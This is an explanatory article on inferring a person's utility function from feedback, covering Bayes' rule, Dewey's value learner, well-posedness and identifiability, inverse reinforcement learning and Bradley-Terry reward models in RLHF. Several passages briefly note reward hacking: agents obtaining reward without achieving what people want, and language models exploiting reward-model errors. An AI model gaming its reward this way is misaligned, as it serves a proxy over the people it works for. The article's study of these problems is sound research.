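# Inferring a person's utility function from feedback: does knowing how the feedback arises make the problem well posed?

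## What does it mean to learn a person's values by Bayesian inference?

Value learning means working out what a person wants from evidence such as choices, ratings or corrections, so that a machine can act on it. In Bayesian value learning, the machine (the learner) assigns a probability to each possible description of the person's preferences and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. The descriptions come from decision theory and the rule for revising their probabilities from statistics. How much the learner can infer depends largely on what it knows or assumes about how the person's preferences produce the evidence.

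A utility function is the usual way to describe a person's preferences. It assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. An outcome may be a single state of the world, such as a cup of tea on the desk, or a whole history of events. When an act's outcome is uncertain, its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In the standard model of rational choice, set out for instance in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

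*What is ambitious value learning?* gives two reasons for learning a person's utility function. First, nobody is likely to write down a good one by hand, since small errors in it can lead to bad results. Second, a machine that has learned what people care about could do better by their standards than they do, while one that only imitates them can at best match them.

### Bayes' rule for utility functions

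Let u be a candidate utility function, f a piece of feedback (any observable evidence of the person's preferences) and s the state of the world in which the person gave it. Bayes' rule then reads

P(u | f, s) ∝ P(u) · P(f | s, u)

The first factor on the right, P(u), is the prior, the probability that the learner gives to u before it sees the feedback. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability it gives to u afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get probabilities, the learner computes the product for every candidate in the pool and divides each product by their sum. This form of the rule also assumes that the state alone is no evidence about the person's tastes, so that P(u | s) equals P(u).

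Statisticians call the last factor the likelihood. In value learning it is a feedback mapping, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback the person might produce, for each utility function and state. It is the only link between what the learner sees and what the person wants. For any two candidate utility functions, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods, so feedback shifts the odds only if the mapping makes it more likely under one candidate than under the other. The mapping amounts to a theory of how people behave, and somebody has to specify it because Bayes' rule does not supply it.

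For example, a learner serves drinks to a person who is either a tea-lover or a coffee-lover, and it initially gives each possibility probability 1/2. The person's favourite drink has utility 1 and the other has utility 0. The person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its utility). The constant β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the favourite approaches 1. With β = 1, a tea-lover chooses tea with probability e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73 and coffee with probability 0.27. These probabilities are swapped for a coffee-lover.

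Suppose the person chooses tea. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.73 for tea-lover and 0.5 × 0.27 for coffee-lover. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives tea-lover a posterior of 0.73. If each choice depends only on the person's tastes and not on earlier choices, every further tea multiplies the odds of tea-lover by e ≈ 2.72, and every coffee divides them by e.

| Choices seen so far | Odds, tea-lover to coffee-lover | P(tea-lover) |
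|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.50 |
| one tea | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| two teas | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| three teas | 20.1 | 0.95 |
| three teas, one coffee | 7.39 | 0.88 |

The state s also affects the inference. If the café has run out of coffee, tea-lovers and coffee-lovers both take tea with probability 1, so the likelihoods are equal and the posterior stays at 0.50. A learner that left s out of its mapping would treat the choice of tea as evidence and raise the posterior to 0.73.

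The prior's influence fades gradually. After observing three choices of tea, a learner that initially gave tea-lover a probability of 0.1 raises it to only 0.69, while the learner that started with equal probabilities reaches 0.95.

### Dewey's value learner

Bayes' rule gives the learner probabilities, but the learner must still decide how to act on them. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes an agent that does both. The paper starts by criticising reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to collect as much of it as possible. Such an agent aims to maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal. However carefully people assign the reward, it is only a proxy for what they want, and a capable enough agent may find ways to get the reward without achieving what they want.

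Dewey's value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions in place of the reward. Write h for a complete interaction history, meaning everything the learner does and observes up to some final step. At each point the learner picks the action a that maximises

Σ_h P(h | past, a) · Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h)

The outer sum runs over the histories that might follow from the action, each weighted by its probability. The inner sum scores a history by every candidate utility function, each weighted by its probability given that history. *Value learners and wireheading* explains that these are the probabilities the learner would assign if that history occurred, which may differ from the ones it assigns now.

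This detail gives the learner a reason to gather evidence before acting. In the café, serving either drink at once has an expected utility of 0.5. If the learner first watches the person choose once and then serves the same drink, it will be right with probability 0.73. If it watches three choices and serves the drink chosen most often, that probability rises to 0.82. The value learner therefore watches first, unless waiting would lose more utility than watching gains.

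An agent with a fixed utility function behaves differently. If its designer sets the value of tea at 1 and coffee at 0, it will keep serving tea to a person who has ordered coffee a hundred times, because the orders don't affect what it maximises. A reward maximiser that is rewarded whenever the person presses a "satisfied" button will serve whatever gets the button pressed, and it values the drink only as a means to that.

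Mathematically, a value learner can also be described as an agent with a fixed utility function. The inner sum in Dewey's formula, Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h), assigns a number to each history, so it is itself a utility function, fixed from the start. The value learner is distinctive because this function depends on the evidence in the history. The learner's own actions help produce that evidence, so it may have a motive to steer its own learning, and Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, asks when it does.

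Because this approach relies on utility functions over histories, it matters which of them an agent can coherently maximise. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study this question in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a general agent. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, giving simpler hypotheses more weight, and maximises expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with a utility function over histories, partly because AI alignment may require a utility function that users can specify. They find that some of these functions cannot be maximised. In their counterexample, an agent gets utility only the first time it takes a certain action, and the amount is 1 − 1/t at step t. Acting one step later always yields more utility, but never acting yields none, so no policy is best.

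Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that after a long enough beginning, no continuation of the history can change its utility by much. The utility function in the counterexample is not continuous, because an agent that has waited a million steps can still end up with either nearly 1 or 0. Dewey's learner has an optimal policy as long as it has a last step and finitely many possible actions and observations, because it then has only finitely many plans to compare.

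Histories that end early raise a further difficulty. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of events and then nothing, which can be interpreted as the agent's death or as ignorance of what follows. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action brings a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky action brings 2 but ends the interaction half the time. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If the missing steps count for nothing, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. A cautious agent that treats the missing steps as ignorance would assign them the worst available reward, which here is 1 per step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, more than playing safe. A utility function for such an agent therefore has to cover histories that end early, and feedback about ordinary days may reveal little about how to value them.

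The larger gap in Dewey's proposal is that it leaves P(u | h) unspecified. Dewey says value learners can learn any unknown utility function if their designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about it, but the formula places no restriction on that idea. A designer could treat the number of pigeons on the roof as evidence for a utility function that values coffee, and the learner would act on that evidence. The feedback mapping is the Bayesian way to fill this gap, but whether the learner is right about people then depends entirely on whether the mapping is right about them.

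### When is the problem well posed?

Suppose the designer knows the mapping. We can then use a standard mathematical test, well-posedness, to ask whether the inference has a proper answer. In 1902 Jacques Hadamard called a problem well posed if its solution is "possible et déterminé" (possible and determined). *Bayesian Inverse Problems Are Usually Well-Posed* (Latz, 2023) gives the modern definition, which requires that a solution exist, be unique, and depend continuously on the data. The last condition, called stability, means that a slight change in the data must not change the solution greatly.

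The test applies most often to inverse problems, in which one reasons backwards from effects to causes, for instance from water pressure in a few wells to the permeability of the surrounding rock. Learning a utility function is also an inverse problem. The utility function is the hidden cause, the feedback is the effect, and the feedback mapping leads from one to the other. Existence requires that some utility function in the pool account for the feedback, and uniqueness requires that only one do so. Stability requires that a small change in the feedback, such as one slip of the person's hand or a slightly higher rating, not greatly change the inferred utility function.

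If the problem is to find the one utility function behind the feedback, it usually has no unique solution. Latz gives a short proof for data of the form "signal plus noise". If the noise can take any value, every candidate cause fits the data exactly, because noise can make up whatever difference is left. The café example has the same problem. Three teas may come from a tea-lover, or from a coffee-lover who went against their own taste three times in a row. The second explanation is possible, although its likelihood is only 0.02.

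The Bayesian approach changes what counts as a solution. In the textbook treatment by Sanz-Alonso, Stuart and Taeb (2023), *Bayesian Inverse Problems and Well-Posedness*, the solution is the posterior distribution itself. A learner that reports "tea-lover with probability 0.95" has solved the problem in this sense, and the coffee-lover with the wayward hand is part of the solution. Stuart (2010), in *Inverse Problems*, carried Hadamard's conditions over to this setting: the posterior should exist, be unique, and change by no more than a constant times any small change in the data. Stuart measured the change in the posterior by the Hellinger distance, which for a finite pool is

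d(p, q) = √( ½ · Σ_u (√p(u) − √q(u))² )

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no candidate in common. In the café, the posterior after one tea is 0.17 from the prior. Researchers still use the template, for example in *A Bayesian approach to inverse problems in spaces of measures* (2025).

Stuart's limit on the rate of change is hard to verify when the mapping from causes to data is complicated or hidden inside software. Latz (2019), in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, asked only for continuity, which is all that Hadamard's idea needs, and found four conditions that guarantee it. They concern the likelihood:

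- Every possible piece of data has a positive likelihood under every candidate.
- The likelihood has a finite average under the prior.
- One function with a finite average bounds the likelihood for all data at once.
- The likelihood changes continuously with the data.

For a person who chooses among a few options, the two middle conditions hold automatically, since no probability exceeds 1. The first condition can fail. Suppose the learner assumes a perfectly consistent person, who always takes their favourite drink, and then sees the person choose tea once and coffee once. Both candidates have likelihood 0, so the sum in Bayes' rule is 0 and no posterior exists. This can't happen if the learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with finite β, because every choice then has a positive probability.

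Rounding can break continuity. Suppose the person rates a cup of tea, and the rating equals the tea's utility plus standard Gaussian noise. A rating of 0.99 gives tea-lover a posterior of 0.620, and a rating of 1.00 gives 0.622. If the learner first rounds every rating down to a whole number, the same two ratings give 0.38 and 0.62. Latz finds similar jumps in a numerical example with rounded data.

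Choices are discrete, so requiring the posterior to be continuous in the data is trivial. For discrete data, Latz suggests comparing posteriors whose data differ by a single count. In the café example, replacing one tea with one coffee divides the odds by e^(2β). That is a factor of about 7.4 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 5, so one slip can change the result more when the learner assumes the person is more consistent.

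A small change in the posterior can change the learner's behaviour abruptly. When the probability that the person is a tea-lover rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the learner switches from coffee to tea. By its own estimate the switch matters little, because the two drinks have almost the same expected utility near the threshold. A learner that kept only its single best guess could not tell that the decision was close.

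These conditions are mild, and they become milder still with Gaussian noise. Latz proves that for finitely many measurements with Gaussian noise in every direction, the Bayesian problem is well posed for any prior and practically any function from causes to data. (The function only has to be measurable, a technical requirement that nearly every function one could write down meets.) These functions include one that sends every cause to the same value. Data produced that way carry no information about the cause, so the likelihood is the same for all candidates and cancels out of Bayes' rule, leaving the posterior equal to the prior. This posterior exists, is unique, and is perfectly stable, since no data can change it.

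So the calculation can be well posed even when the person's values stay undetermined. Value learning needs a stronger property, which statisticians call identifiability. It means that unlimited feedback would single out the person's utility function, up to differences that do not affect any decision. The café that offers both drinks has this property, because a tea-lover picks tea 73 per cent of the time in the long run and the posterior approaches certainty. In the café without coffee, a learner that starts with a probability of 1/2 that the person is a coffee-lover still has that probability after a thousand orders of tea. If the designer had started it at 0.9, it would still be at 0.9, and it would serve coffee on the day the new beans arrived.

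## What must be assumed about how feedback is produced?

Researchers have proposed feedback mappings for many kinds of evidence, from ratings to pressing an off switch. Most describe the person as making a noisy choice, and they differ in the options the person chooses between and what each option leads to.

### Reports, demonstrations, comparisons and written rewards

The simplest mapping treats feedback as a direct report. The person looks at a state s and names its utility:

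r = u(s)

The likelihood is 1 for every utility function that gives s the reported number and 0 for all others. If people report imprecisely, the designer can add a noise term, as in the tea ratings above. But few people could rate their afternoons on a scale that means the same thing every day, which is one reason to infer utilities from choices.

A demonstration is a series of choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from such behaviour. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the return of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, with each step counting for less than the one before. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the demonstrator's actions as evidence in Bayes' rule. Let Q*(s, a; R) be the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Their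 mapping is

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α · Q*(s, a; R))

The constant α has the same role as β in the café example. Because Q* includes later rewards, a learner can infer something from steps that bring no reward themselves, such as walking past a coffee counter towards a tea house. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise return, is not exploring, and follows the same policy (a rule for choosing actions) throughout. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is then the product of the likelihoods of its steps.

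Even a complete demonstration can fit several reward functions. In one example, the demonstrator keeps returning to a state that leads at random to one of three states, including itself. The demonstrator might value any of the three.

Since there are infinitely many possible reward functions, the learner cannot compute the posterior by listing them as in the café. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples from it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, a random walk that visits each reward function about as often as its posterior probability warrants:

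1. Start at a random point on a grid of reward functions and compute the optimal policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring point on the grid at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal there. If not, update it, which usually takes little work because the rewards have barely changed.
4. Move to the new point with probability min(1, P_new / P_old), where P is the posterior probability. Otherwise stay put.
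5. Return to step 2.

Step 4 needs only a ratio of posterior probabilities, so the sum in Bayes' rule cancels out. After many iterations, the average of the visited reward functions approximates the posterior mean. In simulated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, this method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than an earlier method that returned a single reward function.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, found a weakness in the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir treat its normalising constant as the same for every reward function, although it depends on the reward function. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis write it out:

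P(a | s, R, η) = exp(η · Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ_a' exp(η · Q*(s, a'; R))

They also put a prior on the noise parameter η, so the learner need not know it in advance. The café example shows why the denominator matters. A third candidate could give both drinks utility 1. Without the denominator, a choice of tea scores e for both this person and the tea-lover, so the choice doesn't distinguish them. With the denominator, the probability of choosing tea is 0.50 for this person and 0.73 for the tea-lover.

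Researchers still use PolicyWalk, but it has to keep recomputing policies. The ValueWalk algorithm, from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), samples values of Q* first and then works out the rewards from them. This takes less computation, because a reward is the difference between the value of a state and the discounted value of what follows. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments with both algorithms. It also reports that variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, gave uncertainty estimates too unreliable for deciding which demonstrations to request.

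In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two outcomes, A and B, and picks one. The usual mapping is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) = σ(u(A) − u(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as z grows. The café example already used this model, with β = 1. The utilities affect the probability only through their difference. A difference of 3 would raise the probability in the café example from 0.73 to 0.95.

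A reward function that a designer writes by hand can also serve as feedback. In an example from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to meet only grass and dirt, and the robot then meets lava. A robot that took the function literally might drive straight in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the written function, or proxy, as evidence of what the designer wants. They describe a course of events ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and let w be the true weights of these features and w̃ the weights in the proxy. If M is the environment the designer had in mind, the mapping is

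P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w · φ(ξ)]), with ξ produced by a robot that follows w̃ in M

So the designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour in M that scores well by the true weights. If M contains no lava, any given proxy is equally likely under true reward functions that differ only in the value of lava. The robot then learns nothing about lava from the proxy, just as the learner can infer nothing from an order of tea when the coffee has run out.

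This uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. If the prior gives lava an average value of 0, a robot that maximises expected reward will cross it whenever that is the shortest route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning, and in their simulated grid world the robot goes round the lava.

The normalising constant takes a lot of computation because it sums over every proxy the designer might have written, which means working out how the robot would behave under each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum with a sample of proxies. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and multiplies the proxies' likelihoods.

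### One scheme for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put these and other mappings into one scheme with three parts. The person chooses an option c from a set C. A grounding function ψ links each option to a course of events, or to a probability distribution over several. The choice is Boltzmann-rational:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · E[r(ξ) | ψ(c)]) / Σ_c' exp(β · E[r(ξ) | ψ(c')])

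Here r(ξ) is the total reward of the course of events ξ, and the sum runs over all options in C. To describe a new kind of feedback, a designer needs to specify only the options and what each one stands for.

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two courses of events on show | itself |
| Demonstration | everything the person could have demonstrated | itself |
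| Written reward function | every function the designer might have written | the behaviour it produces in the environment the designer had in mind |
| Correction by hand | every push the person could have given | the machine's path, smoothly bent by the push |
| Switching off | press the button or do nothing | stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
| Instruction | every instruction the person might have given | all courses of events that comply with it, equally likely |
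| Praise or scolding | +1 or −1 | what the machine did, or what the person expected |

Ramachandran and Amir's mapping is a variant that applies the noise to each action and not to the demonstration as a whole.

The last row of the table differs from the direct report, r = u(s). Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a machine according to how its performance compared with their expectations. A +1 is then evidence that the machine did better than expected. Someone who expected cold tea may praise a lukewarm cup, and a learner that treated the +1 as a direct report would overestimate how much that person likes lukewarm tea.

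For example, suppose a machine with muddy wheels is bringing a person tea, and the person presses its off button just before it reaches a rug. Pressing the button stands for stopping on the spot, which has utility 0, and doing nothing stands for crossing the rug and delivering the tea. The tea adds 1 to utility. Mud on the rug reduces utility by 2 if the person minds it and by nothing if they don't, so carrying on has utility −1 if they mind and 1 if they don't. With β = 1, the person presses the button with probability 0.73 if they mind the mud and 0.27 if they don't. After the button is pressed, a learner that started with equal odds assigns a probability of 0.73 to the person minding the mud.

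If the person can also steer the machine round the rug, which is worth 1 to both kinds of person, the probabilities of pressing the button fall to 0.24 for the person who minds the mud and 0.16 for the other. The learner's posterior that the person minds the mud is then only 0.61, because someone who minded it would more likely have steered. A third candidate, who wants quiet and for whom any further movement is worth −1 in total, may explain the act better, since this person would press the button with probability 0.58. With only two options, this person was exactly as likely to press it as the one who minds the mud. Jeon and colleagues similarly argue that the type of feedback a person chooses is itself evidence, since a person who switches a machine off has also decided not to correct it.

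### What the designer takes for granted

A designer who uses one of these mappings makes assumptions about the person that the feedback alone may not confirm:

- The learner knows which options the person considered. In an example from Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they did not notice the cheaper ones. A learner that thinks the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging. In a comparison the learner at least knows what it put in front of the person.
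- The learner knows what the person believed. The person chooses by the outcomes they expect, and someone who wrongly thinks the coffee machine is broken will order tea whatever their taste.
- The learner knows how noisy the person's choices are, or has a prior over the noise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey, describe models with a separate β for each annotator. They add that even this can be too simple, since an annotator may be reliable on some topics and careless on others.
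- The utility function stays the same throughout. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, points out that people's preferences drift, even while they are labelling a long series of examples.
- Each piece of feedback is independent of the others, given the utility function, so the learner can multiply their likelihoods. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes a case where this failed. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, but one ranking contains much less information than 36 separate judgements. When the developers shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted, so they grouped the pairs from each prompt and averaged them.

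### Mappings for people with false beliefs or little patience

Boltzmann noise can explain occasional mistakes, but some human errors are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Under a Boltzmann mapping, every cigarette is further evidence that this person prefers smoking.

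Evans and colleagues build two systematic errors into the mapping. The person chooses by their own beliefs about the world, which may be false, and they discount the future hyperbolically, so that a utility u at delay d counts for

u / (1 + k·d)

With k = 1 and d in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them today. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the person prefers the $110, because it is now worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23.

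The same reversal can lead a person to act against their own plan. Suppose a doughnut gives a utility of 10 when eaten and −8 one step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café gives 3 and then 9. Without discounting, the meal totals 12 and the doughnut 2. The way to the café leads past a doughnut shop. Three steps before the shop and five before the café, the meal has a discounted value of 1.79 and the doughnut 0.90, so the person sets out for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut's value is 6 and the meal's is 3.25, so the person goes in. Evans and colleagues call someone who does not foresee this change of mind naive. A sophisticated person foresees it and may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

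In one of their examples, a person twice goes into a doughnut shop they are passing, and on a third trip goes to a vegetarian café. A learner whose mapping has no hyperbolic discounting infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the third trip as noise. With hyperbolic discounting in the mapping, the same trips weakly support the opposite conclusion, with a posterior probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. That probability rises if the learner's prior makes very noisy choices less likely.

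A person's behavior has more possible explanations if they can hold false beliefs. Suppose someone takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at the vegetarian café. They may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The route is evidence that they like noodles only if they believed the shop was open.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain such routes after showing them two earlier trips in which the walker had gone to the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. The richer mapping therefore agrees with how people interpret each other. The experiment could not show whether those interpretations are correct, because the walkers were only figures on a diagram and had no real preferences.

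### Reward models for language models

Developers apply the comparison mapping to language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the Bradley-Terry model gives

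P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all the comparisons. This is maximum likelihood estimation of a single reward function, the one that makes the annotators' choices most probable.

According to Lambert, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. If annotators rate answers from 1 to 5, developers commonly keep only which answer was rated higher. Meta used information about how much better the preferred answer was when training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

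The same mapping appears in methods with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Liu and colleagues show that this is still maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry, with an answer's reward expressed through how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the original model was. In another variant, a language model makes the comparisons in place of human annotators, so the data reflect people's preferences only as far as its judgements match theirs. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically, in which case there is no hidden utility function to infer.

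A Bayesian learner would keep a posterior over reward functions, but according to *RewardUQ* (2026), most reward models make only a single estimate and ignore the uncertainty that comes from limited feedback.

In the café example, let d be the utility of tea minus that of coffee, where d can take any value. If the person chooses tea three times out of four, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the d for which σ(d) = 0.75, or about 1.10. Three hundred teas out of 400 give the same estimate. By the usual approximation, the standard error is about 1.2 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, but a learner that keeps only the estimate cannot distinguish the two cases. If the person chooses tea every time, the likelihood keeps rising as d grows, so no maximum-likelihood estimate exists and the problem has no solution in Hadamard's sense. A Bayesian learner with a normal prior over d has a proper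 posterior in all three cases.

For some purposes a single reward function is enough. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the task is fixed and no more feedback will come, the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward is the best choice under the whole posterior. But the reward function with the highest likelihood, or even the highest posterior probability, may be far from the mean when the posterior has several peaks. A learner that keeps only the mean also has no reason to gather evidence before acting, whereas Dewey's value learner does.

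Optimisation makes errors in the estimate more harmful. Liu and colleagues explain that training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates, including kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the comparisons. This can produce long or repetitive answers that score well but people dislike. A learner with an uncertainty estimate s(x, y) can instead maximise r(x, y) − λ·s(x, y), which penalises answers whose reward is uncertain. It can also select the most uncertain answers for annotators to compare.

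Researchers most often estimate this uncertainty with an ensemble, training several reward models and using the spread of their scores. Another method, the Laplace approximation, fits a normal distribution around the best estimate, often only for the network's last layer. In *RewardUQ*'s comparisons, the results depended most on the size of the network and the model it started from. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) sets out a fully Bayesian version, with a normal prior over the reward weights and the Bradley-Terry likelihood. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the standard reward model as the special case in which each weight has a single value instead of a distribution.

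These methods assume that the Bradley-Terry mapping is right when they measure uncertainty. If annotators pick longer answers because they look more thorough, every member of an ensemble trained on those choices can learn to reward length. Their scores will then agree closely, so the measured uncertainty will be low.

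## If the mapping is correct and the person sees everything, what can feedback reveal?

Learning is easiest when the learner knows the feedback mapping, the mapping is correct, the person sees everything they care about, and feedback is unlimited. The learner then knows the exact probability of every response. It can still fail to find the utility function, because two utility functions may produce the same response probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under several common kinds of feedback. An ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the feedback lead to the same decisions.

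### Comparisons determine the return

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with known β compares whole courses of events. Let G(ξ) be the return of a course ξ, and choose any one course ξ₀ as a reference. By the Bradley-Terry model, with β included, the person prefers ξ to ξ₀ with probability

P = σ(β · (G(ξ) − G(ξ₀)))

Solving for the difference in return gives

G(ξ) − G(ξ₀) = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P))

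Unlimited comparisons give the learner P for every ξ, so it knows every return except for one unknown constant, G(ξ₀). The constant adds the same amount to the expected return of every policy and so cannot change which policy is best. This is the core of Skalse and colleagues' proof that such comparisons are enough to find an optimal policy. (If part of the outcome is hidden from the person, the formula gives only the return they believe a course has.)

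The person's mistakes make this possible, because their frequency depends on the size of the difference. A person who never made mistakes would choose the better course every time, however small its advantage. Skalse and colleagues point out that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. A person with β = 1 picks the worse course about 67 times in 10,000 when the difference is 5 and about 25 times when it is 6, so a learner needs a great many comparisons to tell large differences apart.

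### What demonstrations leave open

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can do the same thing for different reasons. For example, suppose a person at home can drink water and stay in, or walk to the street and order tea or coffee there. The utility of each step counts 0.9 times as much as that of the step before. A person who goes out may be a drinker, who goes for the tea, or a stroller, who goes for the walk.

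| | Drinker | Stroller |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for water at home | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for walking to the street | 0 | 1.8 |
| Reward for tea | 2 | 0 |
| Reward for coffee | 1 | −1 |
| Return of staying in | 1 | 1 |
| Return of walking, then tea | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Return of walking, then coffee | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All the returns agree, so the two people behave identically. The stroller's rewards come from the drinker's by potential shaping, a transformation that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with 0 for states in which the course of events has ended. The new reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s' is

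R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ · Φ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the example, Φ is 2 on the street and 0 elsewhere. The walk gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and each order placed on the street loses 2. Over a whole course the changes cancel, because whatever a step adds for entering a state, the next step takes away for leaving it. Only −Φ(starting state) is left. Since this is the same for every course with the same start, the ranking of the options does not change.

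Demonstrations may leave more undetermined than this, depending on how the person chooses actions. An optimal person always takes a best action. If the learner sees such a person walk out and order tea, and knows that the walk is worth 0 and the water 1, it can infer only that tea is worth more than 1.11 and more than coffee. Tea could be worth 2 or 200. Skalse and colleagues show that every reward function with the same best actions as the true one in every state fits the behaviour. Their result assumes that the person sometimes takes each of the best actions, and without that assumption a reward of zero everywhere fits too.

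A Boltzmann-rational person reveals more. The frequencies with which they take two actions a and b in the same state give

Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b) = (1/β) · ln(P(a | s) / P(b | s))

With β = 1, both the drinker and the stroller leave home 69 per cent of the time and, once on the street, order tea 73 per cent of the time. The learner can work out how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good it is to be in that state.

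Researchers also use a third model, maximum causal entropy, in which the person values both reward and variety in their actions. The person still chooses by a Boltzmann formula, but values a state at (1/β) · ln Σ_a exp(β · Q(s, a)) instead of at the value of its best action. With β = 1, a café with two drinks worth 1 each is worth 1.69 to this person and 1 to a Boltzmann-rational person.

Skalse and colleagues prove that both kinds of noisy behaviour leave the same two ambiguities, potential shaping and what they call S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution shifts reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, if a machine dispenses tea or soup with equal probability, a person who values tea at 3 and soup at 1 will use it exactly as often as someone who values tea at 1 and soup at 3. Comparisons of whole courses remove this ambiguity, because the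 person can compare a course that ends in tea with one that ends in soup.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the size of the remaining gap by counting. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, n states with k actions each have n × k rewards. The action frequencies in each state sum to 1, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers free, one for each state. For a maximum-causal-entropy person, Cao and colleagues prove that these are the values of the states. Whatever values v(s) the learner assumes, the reward function

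R(s, a) = (1/β) · ln P(a | s) − γ · Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · v(s') + v(s)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. If v is 0 everywhere, the reward is just (1/β) · ln P(a | s). This describes a person who doesn't care where their actions lead and simply likes the ones they take most often.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that even this odd description gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided the environment and the discount factor stay the same. To pick one reward function from the many that fit, the paper adds an assumption in each state, for instance that doing nothing has a reward of 0. Economists have long done the same in models of choice. The result is the person's own reward function only if the assumption is true of them.

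### Using the reward function somewhere new

Some of these ambiguities matter when circumstances change. Suppose that on hurried mornings the person weights the next step by 0.4 instead of 0.9. The drinker values the trip at 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and usually stays in for the water, which is worth 1. The stroller still gets 1.8 from the walk and usually goes out. A learner that has inferred the wrong one of these two utility functions will mispredict the person on hurried mornings, although it predicted every ordinary morning correctly.

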